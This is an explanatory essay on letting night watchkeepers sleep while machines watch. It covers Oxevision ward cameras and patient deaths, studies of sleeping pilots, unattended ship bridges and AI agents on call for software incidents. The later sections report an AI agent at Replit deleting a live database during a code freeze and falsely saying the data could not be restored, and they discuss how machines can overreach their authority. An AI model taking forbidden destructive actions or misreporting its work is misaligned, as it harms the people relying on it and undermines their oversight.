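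Staff then tried several times to take her vital signs remotely, but the system couldn't take them. The amber tile showed that she was in the bathroom. Staff found her at 16:20, 49 minutes after the reset, and she died on 12 July. Hayes (2023), in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, also describes false records of checks after 14:06. The trust never established who had reset the alert. Staff borrowed one another's security passes, and someone with a visitor's pass also had access to the office.

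In this case, a person dismissed a correct alert from the machine. In the earlier calculation for 1,000 events, such dismissals caused far more misses than over-reliance did. But staff also relied on the system for routine checks. The jury found that they were carrying out most observations through Oxevision. *Morgan-Rose Hart*, published by her mother's barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, adds that this broke the trust's policy and that most of the ward's staff had no training in the system.

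The coroner, Hayes, was more cautious than the jury. Hayes wrote that entries on the observation sheets should have raised concern that some staff "may have been using" Oxevision instead of seeing patients, and that this was still a concern.

### Michael Nolan: the night shift before 10 July 2022

Four days later Michael Nolan, 63, died at Basildon Hospital, in another unit run by the same trust. The jury's criticisms concern the night shift immediately before his death. The accounts his family's lawyers published do not give the hour staff found him.

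Staff were supposed to observe him in person at least four times an hour. According to No5 Chambers' *Neil Shastri-Hurst represents family at inquest* (2024), healthcare assistants repeatedly used Oxevision for these checks, often incorrectly, and seem to have skipped others. Staff eventually found him in cardiac arrest in his bathroom, out of the camera's view. Someone had amended the records to show that staff had observed him there, but CCTV showed they had not. The Lampard Inquiry's counsel also listed his inquest among three that involved staff muting or resetting alarms.

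Of the three findings, this is the clearest on reliance. The jury said that staff had "consistently used Oxevision as a substitute for observations and engagement", and that training had failed to make clear that they must not. It concluded that proper observations might have led to a different outcome. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Jury Finds Serious Failings In The Death Of Michael Nolan* reports that staff had described Nolan as "very happy" hours before he died. Staff might have corrected that impression through a longer conversation, but they could not have done so from a camera's measurements of pulse and breathing.

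### A death that staff recorded as sleep

Nicky Markham died in April 2024, and his inquest ended in May 2026. His case comes closest to the danger that the night experiments did not test. Ison Harrison report that nobody physically checked him for many hours overnight. Staff rarely obtained his vital signs, and did not always go to his room when they failed to. They noted "movement" several times without explaining it, and the last entry recorded him as asleep when he was already dead.

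The coroner found that some staff had misunderstood the system and taken too much reassurance from it. This over-reliance left staff unaware that the patient had died. He died of natural causes, involving an undiagnosed heart condition, and the coroner concluded that earlier help would not have saved him.

The best argument for remote checks is that they let people sleep. That applies to Markham and perhaps to Nolan, but not to Elise Sebastian in the early evening or Morgan-Rose Hart in the afternoon. Neither was asleep in bed, and each needed someone with her. A trust could allow remote checks only for certain sleeping patients at night, but the same tablet works at all hours, so the ward's rules or a change to the software would have to enforce that limit.

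### How good is the evidence that it helps?

Inquests examine deaths, so they can't show how often a camera helps staff to prevent one. Cozens told the inquiry that at one organisation, which she did not name, Oxevision had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in 26 months in which someone could otherwise have come to serious harm. BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* repeated the total without mentioning that it came from a single organisation. Cozens also cited an email from a hospital provider about three attempts at self-harm in two weeks that staff might otherwise have missed.

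The larger figure works out at about two incidents a day. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many wards the organisation had, who decided what counted as an incident, or how many of these patients staff would have reached in time anyway. If even one incident in 20 would have ended in serious harm, the system would have helped to prevent nearly 90 such events, a large benefit. But if staff would have noticed almost all the incidents on their next round, the benefit would be small.

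The company also points to evaluations that report fewer falls, assaults and restraints and less self-harm. It says the hospitals using the system led most of this research, though some of it has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Evaluations like these often compare a ward before and after a change. A ward that buys a monitor after a bad year will probably have a better year next, whether or not the monitor works. New equipment also often comes with extra training and attention, which could also improve results. The inquiry has asked its expert health statisticians to examine some of the evaluations.

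The claim about falls is plausible, particularly on wards for older people, where an alert that someone is getting out of bed gives staff time to reach them. The claim about sleep is also plausible, since staff can check a camera without opening the door. Cozens supported it mainly by describing how intrusive torches and lights are. A better test would compare how often patients wake with and without remote checks, and count those the camera itself keeps awake.

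She said interim results from independent research showed that the vast majority of patients with direct experience of the system felt "as safe or safer" with it in use. That wording combines patients who felt safer with those who felt no difference, and leaves out how the rest felt.

### Consent and distress

Some patients object to the camera even when staff use it as intended. Stop Oxevision, a campaign that current and former inpatients founded in 2023, wants trusts to stop introducing the system until there has been an independent review. Its representative, Hat Porter, told the inquiry that many patients found the system "intrusive, undignified, dehumanising and traumatising". Porter also called it a superficial quick fix for poor staffing and poor practice.

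Several features of the system make these objections understandable. Patients can see the box but can't tell when someone is looking through it. Its lamps may give off a faint red glow, most noticeable at night, and they stay on when staff switch the camera off. At the time of the hearing, staff could open the clear video on a tablet without logging in. Trusts can choose to keep clear video for 24 hours, and the company typically keeps blurred video for three months. Cozens answered "Possibly, yes" when counsel asked her whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy.

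Staff can turn the system off for one room, black boxes hide most of a bathroom doorway, and a trust can have the system notify staff if someone opens the vital signs check too often. But a patient in bed cannot confirm that any of these safeguards are working.

Consent is difficult on a ward where many patients are detained by law and can't leave if they dislike the conditions. In Essex, Oxevision was originally on by default. That is hard to reconcile with Cozens's evidence to the inquiry that it doesn't suit everybody, and that staff should assess each patient and keep discussing it with them.

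A former patient known as Miss B complained that the "frightening" cameras and sensors had made her more unwell while in the Essex trust's care. The health ombudsman partly upheld her complaint, according to Woodward in *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*. The ombudsman ruled on one patient's care, not on the technology, but the finding means distress has to count among the system's possible harms, alongside missed checks.

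### Guidance and the inquiry at the end of 2026

NHS England, which oversees the health service, published principles for using digital technology on mental health wards in February 2025. In April the Essex trust changed its position on Oxevision, particularly on how it seeks consent. The inquiry's counsel said this appeared to be a response to the principles. Stop Oxevision was still concerned about the trust's consent procedures.

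In its reply to the coroner about Elise Sebastian, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (2026) accepts that staff falsified her records and states that Oxevision "must not replace in-person observations or therapeutic engagement". On its children's wards, each staff member now looks after at most three patients on level 2 observation. With four checks an hour per patient, that is at most 12 checks an hour, compared with the 66 that Elise's ward expected of one person. The trust has also changed the alerts so that they sound again every three minutes after a reset.

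These changes deal with some of the failures raised at the inquests, but a repeating alert can't help with checks that staff never make. In its letter, the trust acknowledges that staff still sometimes fail to carry out observations as prescribed, often through "human error", and it relies on audits to catch these failures.

In July 2026, the Lampard Inquiry heard more evidence about Elise's death (*Transcript of Hearing*, 2026). It held further hearings in October and scheduled closing submissions for the end of November. It has not yet made its recommendations. For now, the firmest conclusions about reliance on Oxevision come from the inquests, each of which concerned one death.

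### Remote nurses in US hospitals

Some US hospitals use cameras differently, employing remote staff, sometimes called virtual nurses or telesitters, to watch live video from several rooms, often because the patients are at risk of falling. In some systems, AI flags a patient who is starting to get out of bed. The remote worker can speak to the patient through a loudspeaker and call a nurse on the ward if that isn't enough.

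A remote worker who watches ward video through the night has a job much like a ship's lookout. With Oxevision, by contrast, staff see video only when they open a check or respond to an alert, which intrudes less but leaves long periods when nobody is looking. The remote worker's attention, like a lookout's, fades during hours of quiet video. The remote worker also can't enter the room, so the patient still depends on someone on the ward being free to go.

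## Letting the watchkeeper sleep while the machine watches

People watch quiet screens badly at night and they need the sleep, so it is tempting to send the watchkeeper to bed and have a machine call when something happens. Parents with a seizure alarm already do this. On a ship or an aircraft, the argument for it has five premises:

1. A lone person who stays awake at night adds little.
2. The machine detects what that person would have detected.
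3. The machine calls in time, including when it is unsure.
4. The woken person can take over in the time that is left.
5. The person and the machine seldom fail together.

The argument needs all five. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 59% sure that they all hold.

### One pilot in the cruise

The best evidence comes from aviation. Airlines carry extra pilots on some long flights so that the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots on these flights and have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCOs), in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to assess whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*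 (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings the findings together.

European guidance already allows a milder version, in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal would extend the absence to as much as two and a half hours, including the time the resting pilot needs to wake up and hear what has happened.

The project's experiments used an ordinary autopilot, not an AI system, and one pilot stayed awake to supervise it. Proposals to leave a ship's bridge unattended go further, because nobody would be there to notice what the machine missed or to act while a colleague was still waking up.

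### What an awake person adds

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested the proposal on ten pilots in five crews. The pilots arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany at 3 a.m., after about three and a half hours of sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew on alone. Two crews completed the full rest period of two and a half hours, and the researchers ended it early for the other three.

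Four of the five captains reported high fatigue at some point, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The two who flew the whole period rated their sleepiness at 8 out of 9 after half an hour. One captain said he would probably have ended the rest period himself before long. To avoid waking their colleague, the captains also sat still and made fewer calls to the cabin, though moving and talking normally help keep a pilot alert.

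This only weakly supports the claim that a lone person adds little. The captains were not allowed coffee or food during the experiment, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so nobody can say how much of the sleepiness came from being alone. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 earlier articles and ten other reports on long-haul fatigue, but none of the articles adequately examined a pilot alone in the cockpit for a long time.

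A drowsy person can also be useful after the alarm. One of the first officers woken early by their captains judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs, checked his own work as well as he could, and dealt with an engine fire.

When a ship's master is called to the bridge, an officer who is awake there can explain what is going on, but if the bridge is empty the master has only the alarms. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 masters about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. For the most stressful of these calls, 27 of 37 masters said that the officer's handover had been effective, but only 18 said the same of the automatic alarms.

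### Detecting what nobody asked about

In a two-pilot cockpit, each pilot notices if the other falls ill. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The project found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation, and pilots would probably refuse to wear electrodes. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit, five times as long as pilots in the simulation took to notice. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all.

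Instruments have gaps of this kind because designers build them to detect particular things. AI systems that can describe almost anything can also leave things out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four AI models 64 written descriptions of scans. Each description mentioned a lung nodule and also a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung with air building up around it. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the dangerous finding in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. When Shin told them to report only the nodule, they never mentioned the dangerous finding.

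In that last case the models were following instructions, but a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid anyone to mention a collapsed lung, and the model's compliance would not help a sleeping watchkeeper. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. Two of the models completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten, so a hospital that tested only for nodules would have been satisfied with them.

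The omissions varied widely between models. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out nearly every dangerous finding under the narrow instructions, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96% of the dangerous findings. Empty answers left only nine usable comparisons for GPT-5 on the work-up request. Claude Opus 4.8 still reported 96% when Shin told it that mentioning anything else would count as a failure. The models left out less in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. A buyer would therefore have to test the specific model with the instructions it will have at night.

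As a remedy, Shin also had a second model read each description along with the first model's report and look for anything critical that the report had left out. It found all 24 missing findings, but raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that contained no such danger. At that rate, a second model that reviewed an uneventful scene every minute would raise about 60 false alerts in an eight-hour night. Reviewing the scene once an hour would reduce that to about one, but a new danger could go unreported for most of an hour.

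These were written scenarios, and other language models judged the answers. A ship's camera system is different because its designers set its scope during training, not through an instruction, so nobody can widen it at night by asking a broader question. If they trained it only on vessels, it may not report even a bright distress flare.

### Calling early enough

In the cruise proposal, the lone pilot has to decide when to wake the other, and pilots can be slow to do it. The captains in the A320 simulator hesitated to end the rest period even though they had quickly realised that the situation met the agreed conditions.

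In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) gave crews in an Airbus A350 simulator a less clear-cut case. A passenger became steadily more ill, and there was no rule for when the lone pilot should call for help. According to Zon and Roelen, pilots who called early because they expected to become busier had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

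Ship's officers may also call the master too late. Masters most often named collision avoidance as the reason for their most stressful call, though they must have dealt with many such situations before. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the officers had waited too long to call. The officer on Priscilla never called, probably because he was anxious about his own mistake. One advantage of an automatic system is that it wouldn't delay a call out of embarrassment.

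Having the monitor call the watchkeeper in doubtful cases is harder to arrange. In practice it means lowering the alert threshold, which wakes the watchkeeper more often. The monitor in the earlier example raised 4.8 false alarms a night. If the watchkeeper needed 20 minutes to recover from each one, they would spend 96 minutes of an eight-hour night awake and impaired because of false alarms, and might be better off staying up.

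A machine can also be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. Zon and Roelen give the example of fake GPS signals that produce a believable but false position. Whether a pilot notices them depends on training, experience and alertness. On the Royal Majesty, the two positions the autopilot compared agreed for more than a day, so no threshold for doubt would have triggered a call.

### Waking up to an engine fire

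In the A320 simulator, the first officers in the two crews that completed the rest period slept for an average of 99 of the 130 minutes available. For the other three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after the announcement. Sleep recordings worked for two of these three first officers, who had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began.

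The two crews that completed their rest faced the same fire about an hour after the first officer woke. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each step.

| Step | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust set to idle | 0.9 min | 0.5 min |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
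| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The crews whose rest was cut short were no slower at the urgent steps. They took longer to clear the warning, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but clearing it is not urgent.

Sleep inertia may still be harmful. The times were measured for whole crews, and each crew included a captain who had been awake throughout. Part of the first officer's job was to check the captain's actions, and a groggy first officer might miss errors without slowing the crew down. The crews also had to choose an airport to divert to, but there were too few crews for the researchers to analyse those decisions.

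The conditions were also fairly easy. Both pilots with recordings woke from light sleep after 7 a.m., and sleep inertia is usually worse after deep sleep or during the circadian low. The airport closure had already woken them before the fire started, whereas on a real flight the fire itself might wake them.

One of the three first officers who were woken judged himself unfit. With so few people, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The researchers wanted ten crews, but after ten months of recruiting they had found only five willing to take part. Participation was unpaid, and the proposal being studied is controversial among pilots.

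The project's headline figure of up to 35 minutes for sleep inertia isn't a safe upper limit for someone woken at night, because it matches the top of the range for daytime naps. Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023) reviewed 70 studies for the same project in *Duration of sleep inertia*. Of the 16 that measured how long inertia lasts after a night-time nap or awakening, 12 found that it lasted between 2.5 and 30 minutes. Three others reported up to 40, about 47 and 60 minutes. The 60-minute figure came from medical interns at work, though that study did not test the same people repeatedly.

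Even these figures may be too low, because most of the studies treated inertia as over once people's performance no longer differed significantly from a baseline. A small study can miss a small difference, so its participants may still be somewhat impaired at that point. Nearly all the studies also took place in laboratories, and a real emergency might wake people up faster or overwhelm them.

People are poor judges of their own recovery. In one experiment described in the review, a 30-second sprint on an exercise bike after a two-hour nap made participants feel less sleepy but did not improve their thinking. The first officer who declared himself unfit did what a safety manager would want, but a colleague who felt fine might have been just as impaired.

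A fixed waiting period would avoid relying on how people feel. Under current guidance, a pilot has 20 minutes to recover after a nap in the cockpit. In the A350 study the period was 15 minutes, during which the returning pilot was not allowed to act or help with decisions. Most participants found the rule hard to follow, particularly when the returning pilot was in command. The "resting" pilots hadn't slept, because the researchers had sent them to a briefing room or a coffee bar. Zon and Roelen expect few pilots to keep to such a rule when something has gone wrong.

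According to the 2023 review, the most promising ways to reduce sleep inertia were limiting naps to 20 minutes, caffeine and bright light, but nobody had tested them in an aircraft. Short naps would also defeat part of the proposal's purpose, which is to give pilots a long rest.

### When both fail at once

A sleeping person catches none of the events that the machine misses. If the machine misses a share *m* of events, and the woken person fails to deal with a share *q* of the rest, the total share that goes wrong is

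*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*

If the machine misses 5% and one takeover in ten fails, the combined failure rate is 14.5%. That is better than the 20% missed by the person watching alone in the earlier example, but much worse than the 3.5% for a person who stayed awake beside the machine and trusted it too much, but still dealt with every alert. Most of the 14.5% comes from failed takeovers, so a better way of waking people would help more than a better detector.

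The formula also understates the risk if the same cause can disable both. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, its pilots may have only 15 seconds of useful consciousness. The lone pilot has to put on a mask at once, and in that time the sleeping pilot has to wake, understand what is happening and find one too. A power failure on a ship could disable both the monitor and the alarm in the officer's cabin. Fatigue can also affect both pilots, and one captain in the A320 study worried about a bored, exhausted pilot having to work with one who had just woken up.

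The lone pilot may also need the toilet before the other pilot's rest period ends. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, and the rest period lasts two and a half. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, point out that a lone pilot who can't wait has to hand the aircraft to someone who has just woken up. Simons also worked on the EASA project, so this is not an independent finding, though the point hardly needs independent confirmation.

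In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that the idea is dangerous. Their main concerns were detecting incapacitation, losing the second pilot's checks, and sleep inertia. The manufacturers had not given them details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would make up for a sleeping pilot.

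EASA now wants manufacturers to develop the new cockpit technology and prove its benefit in flights with two pilots first. This order is sensible because a pilot who is awake can notice some of what an incapacitation detector misses, and many of those misses would go unnoticed if the second pilot were asleep.

### Why engine rooms can run unattended

For decades, merchant ships have let engineers sleep on duty. At night the engine room is often empty, and a duty engineer sleeps in a cabin until a conventional automated alarm sounds.

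The arrangement works largely because its assumptions hold better in an engine room than in a cockpit or on a bridge. Most faults there change a temperature, a pressure or a fluid level, which sensors can measure directly. Engineers can list most of these faults in advance and set a limit for each. Automatic safety systems can start a standby pump, or slow or stop the engine, before anyone arrives, so the engineer usually has time to wake up properly. An officer also stays awake on watch on the bridge, where important engine alarms sound too.

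Stopping the engine isn't always safe, for example near rocks in a gale. In that case, the officer on the bridge knows where the rocks are and can call for help or have the crew drop an anchor. A ship with both the engine room and the bridge unattended would lose that protection.

The engineer does not always sleep well either. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes more than 2,000 days of data from 11 ships. On the ships with unattended engine rooms, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If alarms came at random, that would mean an average of one a night. Many of these alarms are probably unnecessary, since Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) concludes that most alarms on the ships it studied had little operational value.

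Too many alarms can also lead crews to disable the circuits that a sleeping engineer depends on completely. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*, a report on the same research, describes crews who silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the alarm circuits.

Much of this can be fixed. The ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of the total on average, and one cruise ship cut its alarms by 21% in a week by working through its own top ten. Lloyd's Register sells advice on alarm management, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the repairs were ordinary, such as correcting badly installed or adjusted sensors. A camera that mistakes waves for boats would be harder to tune, because the sea changes from night to night.

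### An empty bridge and its time budget

Some engineers want to treat the bridge the same way. ABB's paper *The Bridge Zero concept and the lookout requirements* proposes a bridge that is "conditionally and periodically" unattended. The proposal mainly concerns the open sea, with no land in sight and other vessels generally far away. The AI lookout would be the kind of camera system described earlier.

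The paper presents letting the watchkeeper sleep as the next step in a long development. Autopilots took over steering, and electronic devices now pick up sound signals on closed bridges. By day, under the right conditions, one officer may already serve as both officer and lookout. But letting the watchkeeper sleep would be the first of these steps to leave nobody awake on the bridge.

ABB bases its case mainly on a comparison with human eyesight like the one described earlier. But a lookout also has to report any significant change in the surroundings, which takes judgement. ABB concedes that this duty is "hard to translate into an algorithm" and may be the most important part of the job. The models in Shin's experiment had a similar problem, since they reported what the task named and left out other things that mattered.

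Even a camera that never missed a vessel would have to detect it early enough. The condition is

time available > detection + waking + recovery + briefing + action

Suppose the system detects a vessel 6 nautical miles away, and the two ships are approaching each other at a combined 30 knots. They will meet in 12 minutes. The ships would cover 10 nautical miles in the 20 minutes that a pilot gets to recover from a nap, and 17.5 in 35 minutes. So the other vessel would arrive before the officer had recovered, even if everything else took no time.

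The other steps would take 10 minutes if done quickly: one to confirm the detection, two to wake the officer and get them to the bridge, two for a briefing and five for the manoeuvre. Adding 20 minutes of recovery brings the total to 30 minutes, which at 30 knots requires a detection distance of 15 miles. The table shows how long the officer would have at the distances ABB calculates for its camera.

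| Vessel | Detection distance (nautical miles) | Time available at 15 knots | Time available at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small boat, 4.7 m | 2.1 | 8 min | 4 min |
| Pleasure boat, 7 m | 3.1 | 12 min | 6 min |
| Pleasure boat, 10 m | 6.2 | 25 min | 12 min |
| Medium tanker, 206 m | 15.3 | 61 min | 31 min |
| Very large tanker, 378 m | 19.9 | 80 min | 40 min |

Only the tankers leave the officer 30 minutes, and radar and AIS would normally warn of those anyway. The camera matters most for small boats, which may not broadcast their position and can be hard to pick out on radar. For them, the time is too short even at 15 knots. These distances also hold only in perfect visibility, with the camera at full zoom and already pointing the right way.

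Masters already manage with less time than this. Those in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed about three minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and had about eight in their most stressful call. So they can't have been waiting 20 minutes to recover, and waking the master doesn't always lead to a collision. But the figures come from memory, and masters whose calls ended in disaster may have been less likely to respond. The averages also don't separate masters who were asleep from those who were already up. Most importantly, an officer was awake on the bridge and could turn the ship before the master arrived.

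Without the recovery period, ten minutes is enough for the 10-metre boat at 30 knots and the 7-metre boat at 15. The proposal therefore depends on whether shipowners are willing to let an officer make a collision-avoidance decision alone within minutes of waking. The study of woken pilots gives little support for that, because the pilots had an alert captain beside them and one of the three still wasn't fit to help.

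Supporters can fairly reply that some bridges are already unattended. On BBC Marmara and Kairit, the officer was asleep, the watch alarm was off and nothing was set up to wake anyone. A planned rest with a working camera and an alarm beside the bed would have been safer. But an awake officer with the same equipment would also have been safer, and a regulator has to compare the planned rest with that.

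The ship could also gain time by slowing down automatically. If it slowed from 15 knots to 5 as soon as it detected the other vessel, the combined speed would fall from 30 knots to 20, and the two ships would take 18 minutes to cover the 6 miles between them. That is still less than the recovery period alone, and the actual time would be shorter because a loaded ship takes a long time to slow down. To keep clear until the officer was ready, the ship would also have to change course, so the machine would be making the decision it was supposed to wake the officer to make.

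## When the machine does more than it was asked to do

A ship's monitor might call for help and also change course while the officer is still waking up. This is delegation if the shipowner authorised it beforehand and the officer knows that. When a machine does more of the watch than anyone authorised, it is overreach.

### Three forms of overreach

A machine can act outside its authority by doing something that a responsible person has forbidden or never allowed, such as deleting a database during a ban on changes.

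A machine's role can also grow through habit, without anyone deciding that it should. The ward cameras in Essex came to replace visits in this way, against the trust's policy. The machine may work as designed while people stop carrying out their own duties.

Finally, a machine can act by default when nobody answers its request. Suppose a program sends an engineer a request at 3 a.m. to approve a server restart, and its settings let it go ahead after ten minutes without a reply. If the engineer sleeps through the message, the program restarts the server without anyone's approval. This is overreach unless someone deliberately chose the ten-minute rule for that action and told the engineer about it.

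Designers can also make a system treat the lack of a human answer as a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safety check on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. If it is running with nobody to ask, the process ends. This is safer for the data, but a repair that stops at 3 a.m. may leave a service down until morning.

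In all three forms, it helps to distinguish permission, which is what the computer system lets the machine do, from authority, which is what a responsible person has decided it may do. If a machine has permission to do much more than it has authority to do, the only safeguard against overreach is that it follows its instructions.

### Night duty for computer systems

An on-call engineer carries a phone that rings when monitoring software detects trouble, such as a sudden rise in errors. The engineer has to judge whether the problem is real, limit the damage, call colleagues if necessary and record what happened. Limiting the damage usually means restarting something, going back to an earlier version of the software (a rollback) or sending traffic to other servers. A permanent fix can often wait until morning.

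In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, describes teams of about four people who share on-call duty around the clock. An engineer might get a call at 3 a.m. and another at 4:30, and still have to look professional at a 9 a.m. meeting. Palcuie's own team avoids most of these night calls by handing over from London to the American west coast at 6 p.m., which requires colleagues in both places.

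Security analysts keep a similar watch for intruders. They sort through alerts and may lock an account or disconnect a computer from the network. Unlike a failing server, an intruder can choose when to attack and try to manipulate the monitor. If a monitor locks accounts after suspicious logins, an attacker could trigger it to lock out the staff who would otherwise respond.

### Five steps of delegation

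Darin Pope, a host of the podcast DevOps Paradox, divides the delegation of this work into five steps in the episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026).

| Step | What the machine does at 3 a.m. | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Wakes the engineer | Everything else |
| Act on a known pattern | Restarts or rolls back when a fault matches a pattern | Faults that match no pattern |
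| Propose a cause | Reads logs and recent changes, and names a probable cause | Checking the cause and making the repair |
| Propose a fix | Writes the repair and waits | Approving or rejecting it |
| Fix alone | Makes the repair | Finding out later whether it was right |

The steps rank tasks by difficulty, not by how much authority they require. A program that restarts a server when it detects a known pattern changes a live system without human approval, and conventional automation has done this for years. An AI agent that proposes a cause for a fault needs far more skill but doesn't change the system. A company could therefore reasonably let an agent investigate every fault before letting it restart any server.

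Pope doubts that machines will be able to fix faults alone in the next few years. If a program crashes because a value is missing, an agent might add a line that skips the missing value without finding out why it was missing, which would stop the alert but leave the fault in place. His guest Nawaz Dhandala, whose company sells monitoring software, would give an AI agent the pager today, though he would not have done so six months earlier. He still wants a person to approve changes to live systems.

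### Where companies stood in late 2026

Engineers report that the AI agents in their companies' operations investigate widely and make small repairs, while people still approve most of the consequential ones. These companies all sell AI or software for managing it, so they have reason to present the results favorably.

Google's agent, AI Operator, is the first responder to some production alerts. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that the agent repairs minor incidents alone but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It has handled thousands of incidents. If it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it passes the investigation and its notes to a person.

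The agent can't change Google's systems directly. It has to send each proposed action to a separate control system, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems high, the control system stops the agent from acting alone and asks an engineer to approve the action. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses all the agents' actions at once.

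Google found that the average time to contain an incident fell by 10% when engineers received an AI-generated theory of the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no comparable figure for how often AI Operator's own repairs are right, but they describe one case in which it diagnosed the wrong cause and failed to fix the problem.

At Anthropic, the AI model Claude responds first when the company's system for testing and releasing software fails. *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. For repairs, it mostly proposes code that the on-call engineer reviews and merges. But Claude also decides whether an alert can wait until morning. Under one sample rule, it calls the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release, and otherwise only makes a note. That is a large responsibility,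 because if Claude wrongly decides not to call, no engineer is awake to correct it. Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude makes this mistake.

Palcuie, whose team keeps Claude running for customers, is more cautious. He says Claude does not fix his team's incidents, though he considers it superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, it traced a run of errors to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images and concluded that the accounts were part of a fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

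But Claude also mistook a correlation for a cause. When Anthropic's servers lose a store of saved calculations, they have to redo the work, so errors and traffic rise together. Claude kept concluding that customers were sending more requests and that the company needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. An agent with authority to add servers would have made the wrong repair each time, and a new engineer would probably have found its reasoning convincing.

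The Amazon team behind Kiro, the company's coding agent, also leaves the decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning. An agent had a diagnosis ready 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer replied with a one-sentence decision. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information. The remaining 3.1% could do damage, and their low share is a poor measure of how much harm they might cause.

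Agents may be better at watching a process than repairing it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of AI models but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs them. A night team could use agents to monitor a process without relying on them to repair it.

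Some smaller companies have gone about as far. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that go from an alert to a proposed code change without routine human involvement.

In the arrangement Dhandala describes, the engineer sleeps until the agent has prepared a repair, then has to judge it within minutes of waking, when sleep inertia is likely to be worst. If the agent called when it started investigating, the engineer would have about 14 minutes to wake up properly. But the agent would then also wake the engineer for faults it later decides are harmless. A team could compromise by having the agent call early only when the alert looks serious enough to need a decision.

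### Replit: a ban without a lock

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, a ban on changes to the live system, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back, but he later recovered it himself.

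When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked. Its answer is poor evidence of why it acted. A language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its earlier output, and this one had just been wrong about the backup.

Lemkin asked how anyone could use the tool on a live system if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Masad said the company had started separating test databases from live ones automatically and was improving its rollback system. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

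Separating the databases was a better remedy than a more strongly worded ban because it removed the agent's access to live data during testing. After the deletion, Lemkin relied too much on the agent, initially believing its claim about what data could be recovered. He later told Fortune that with more experience he would have had the same accident but would have challenged that claim.

### Amazon: a tool with too much access

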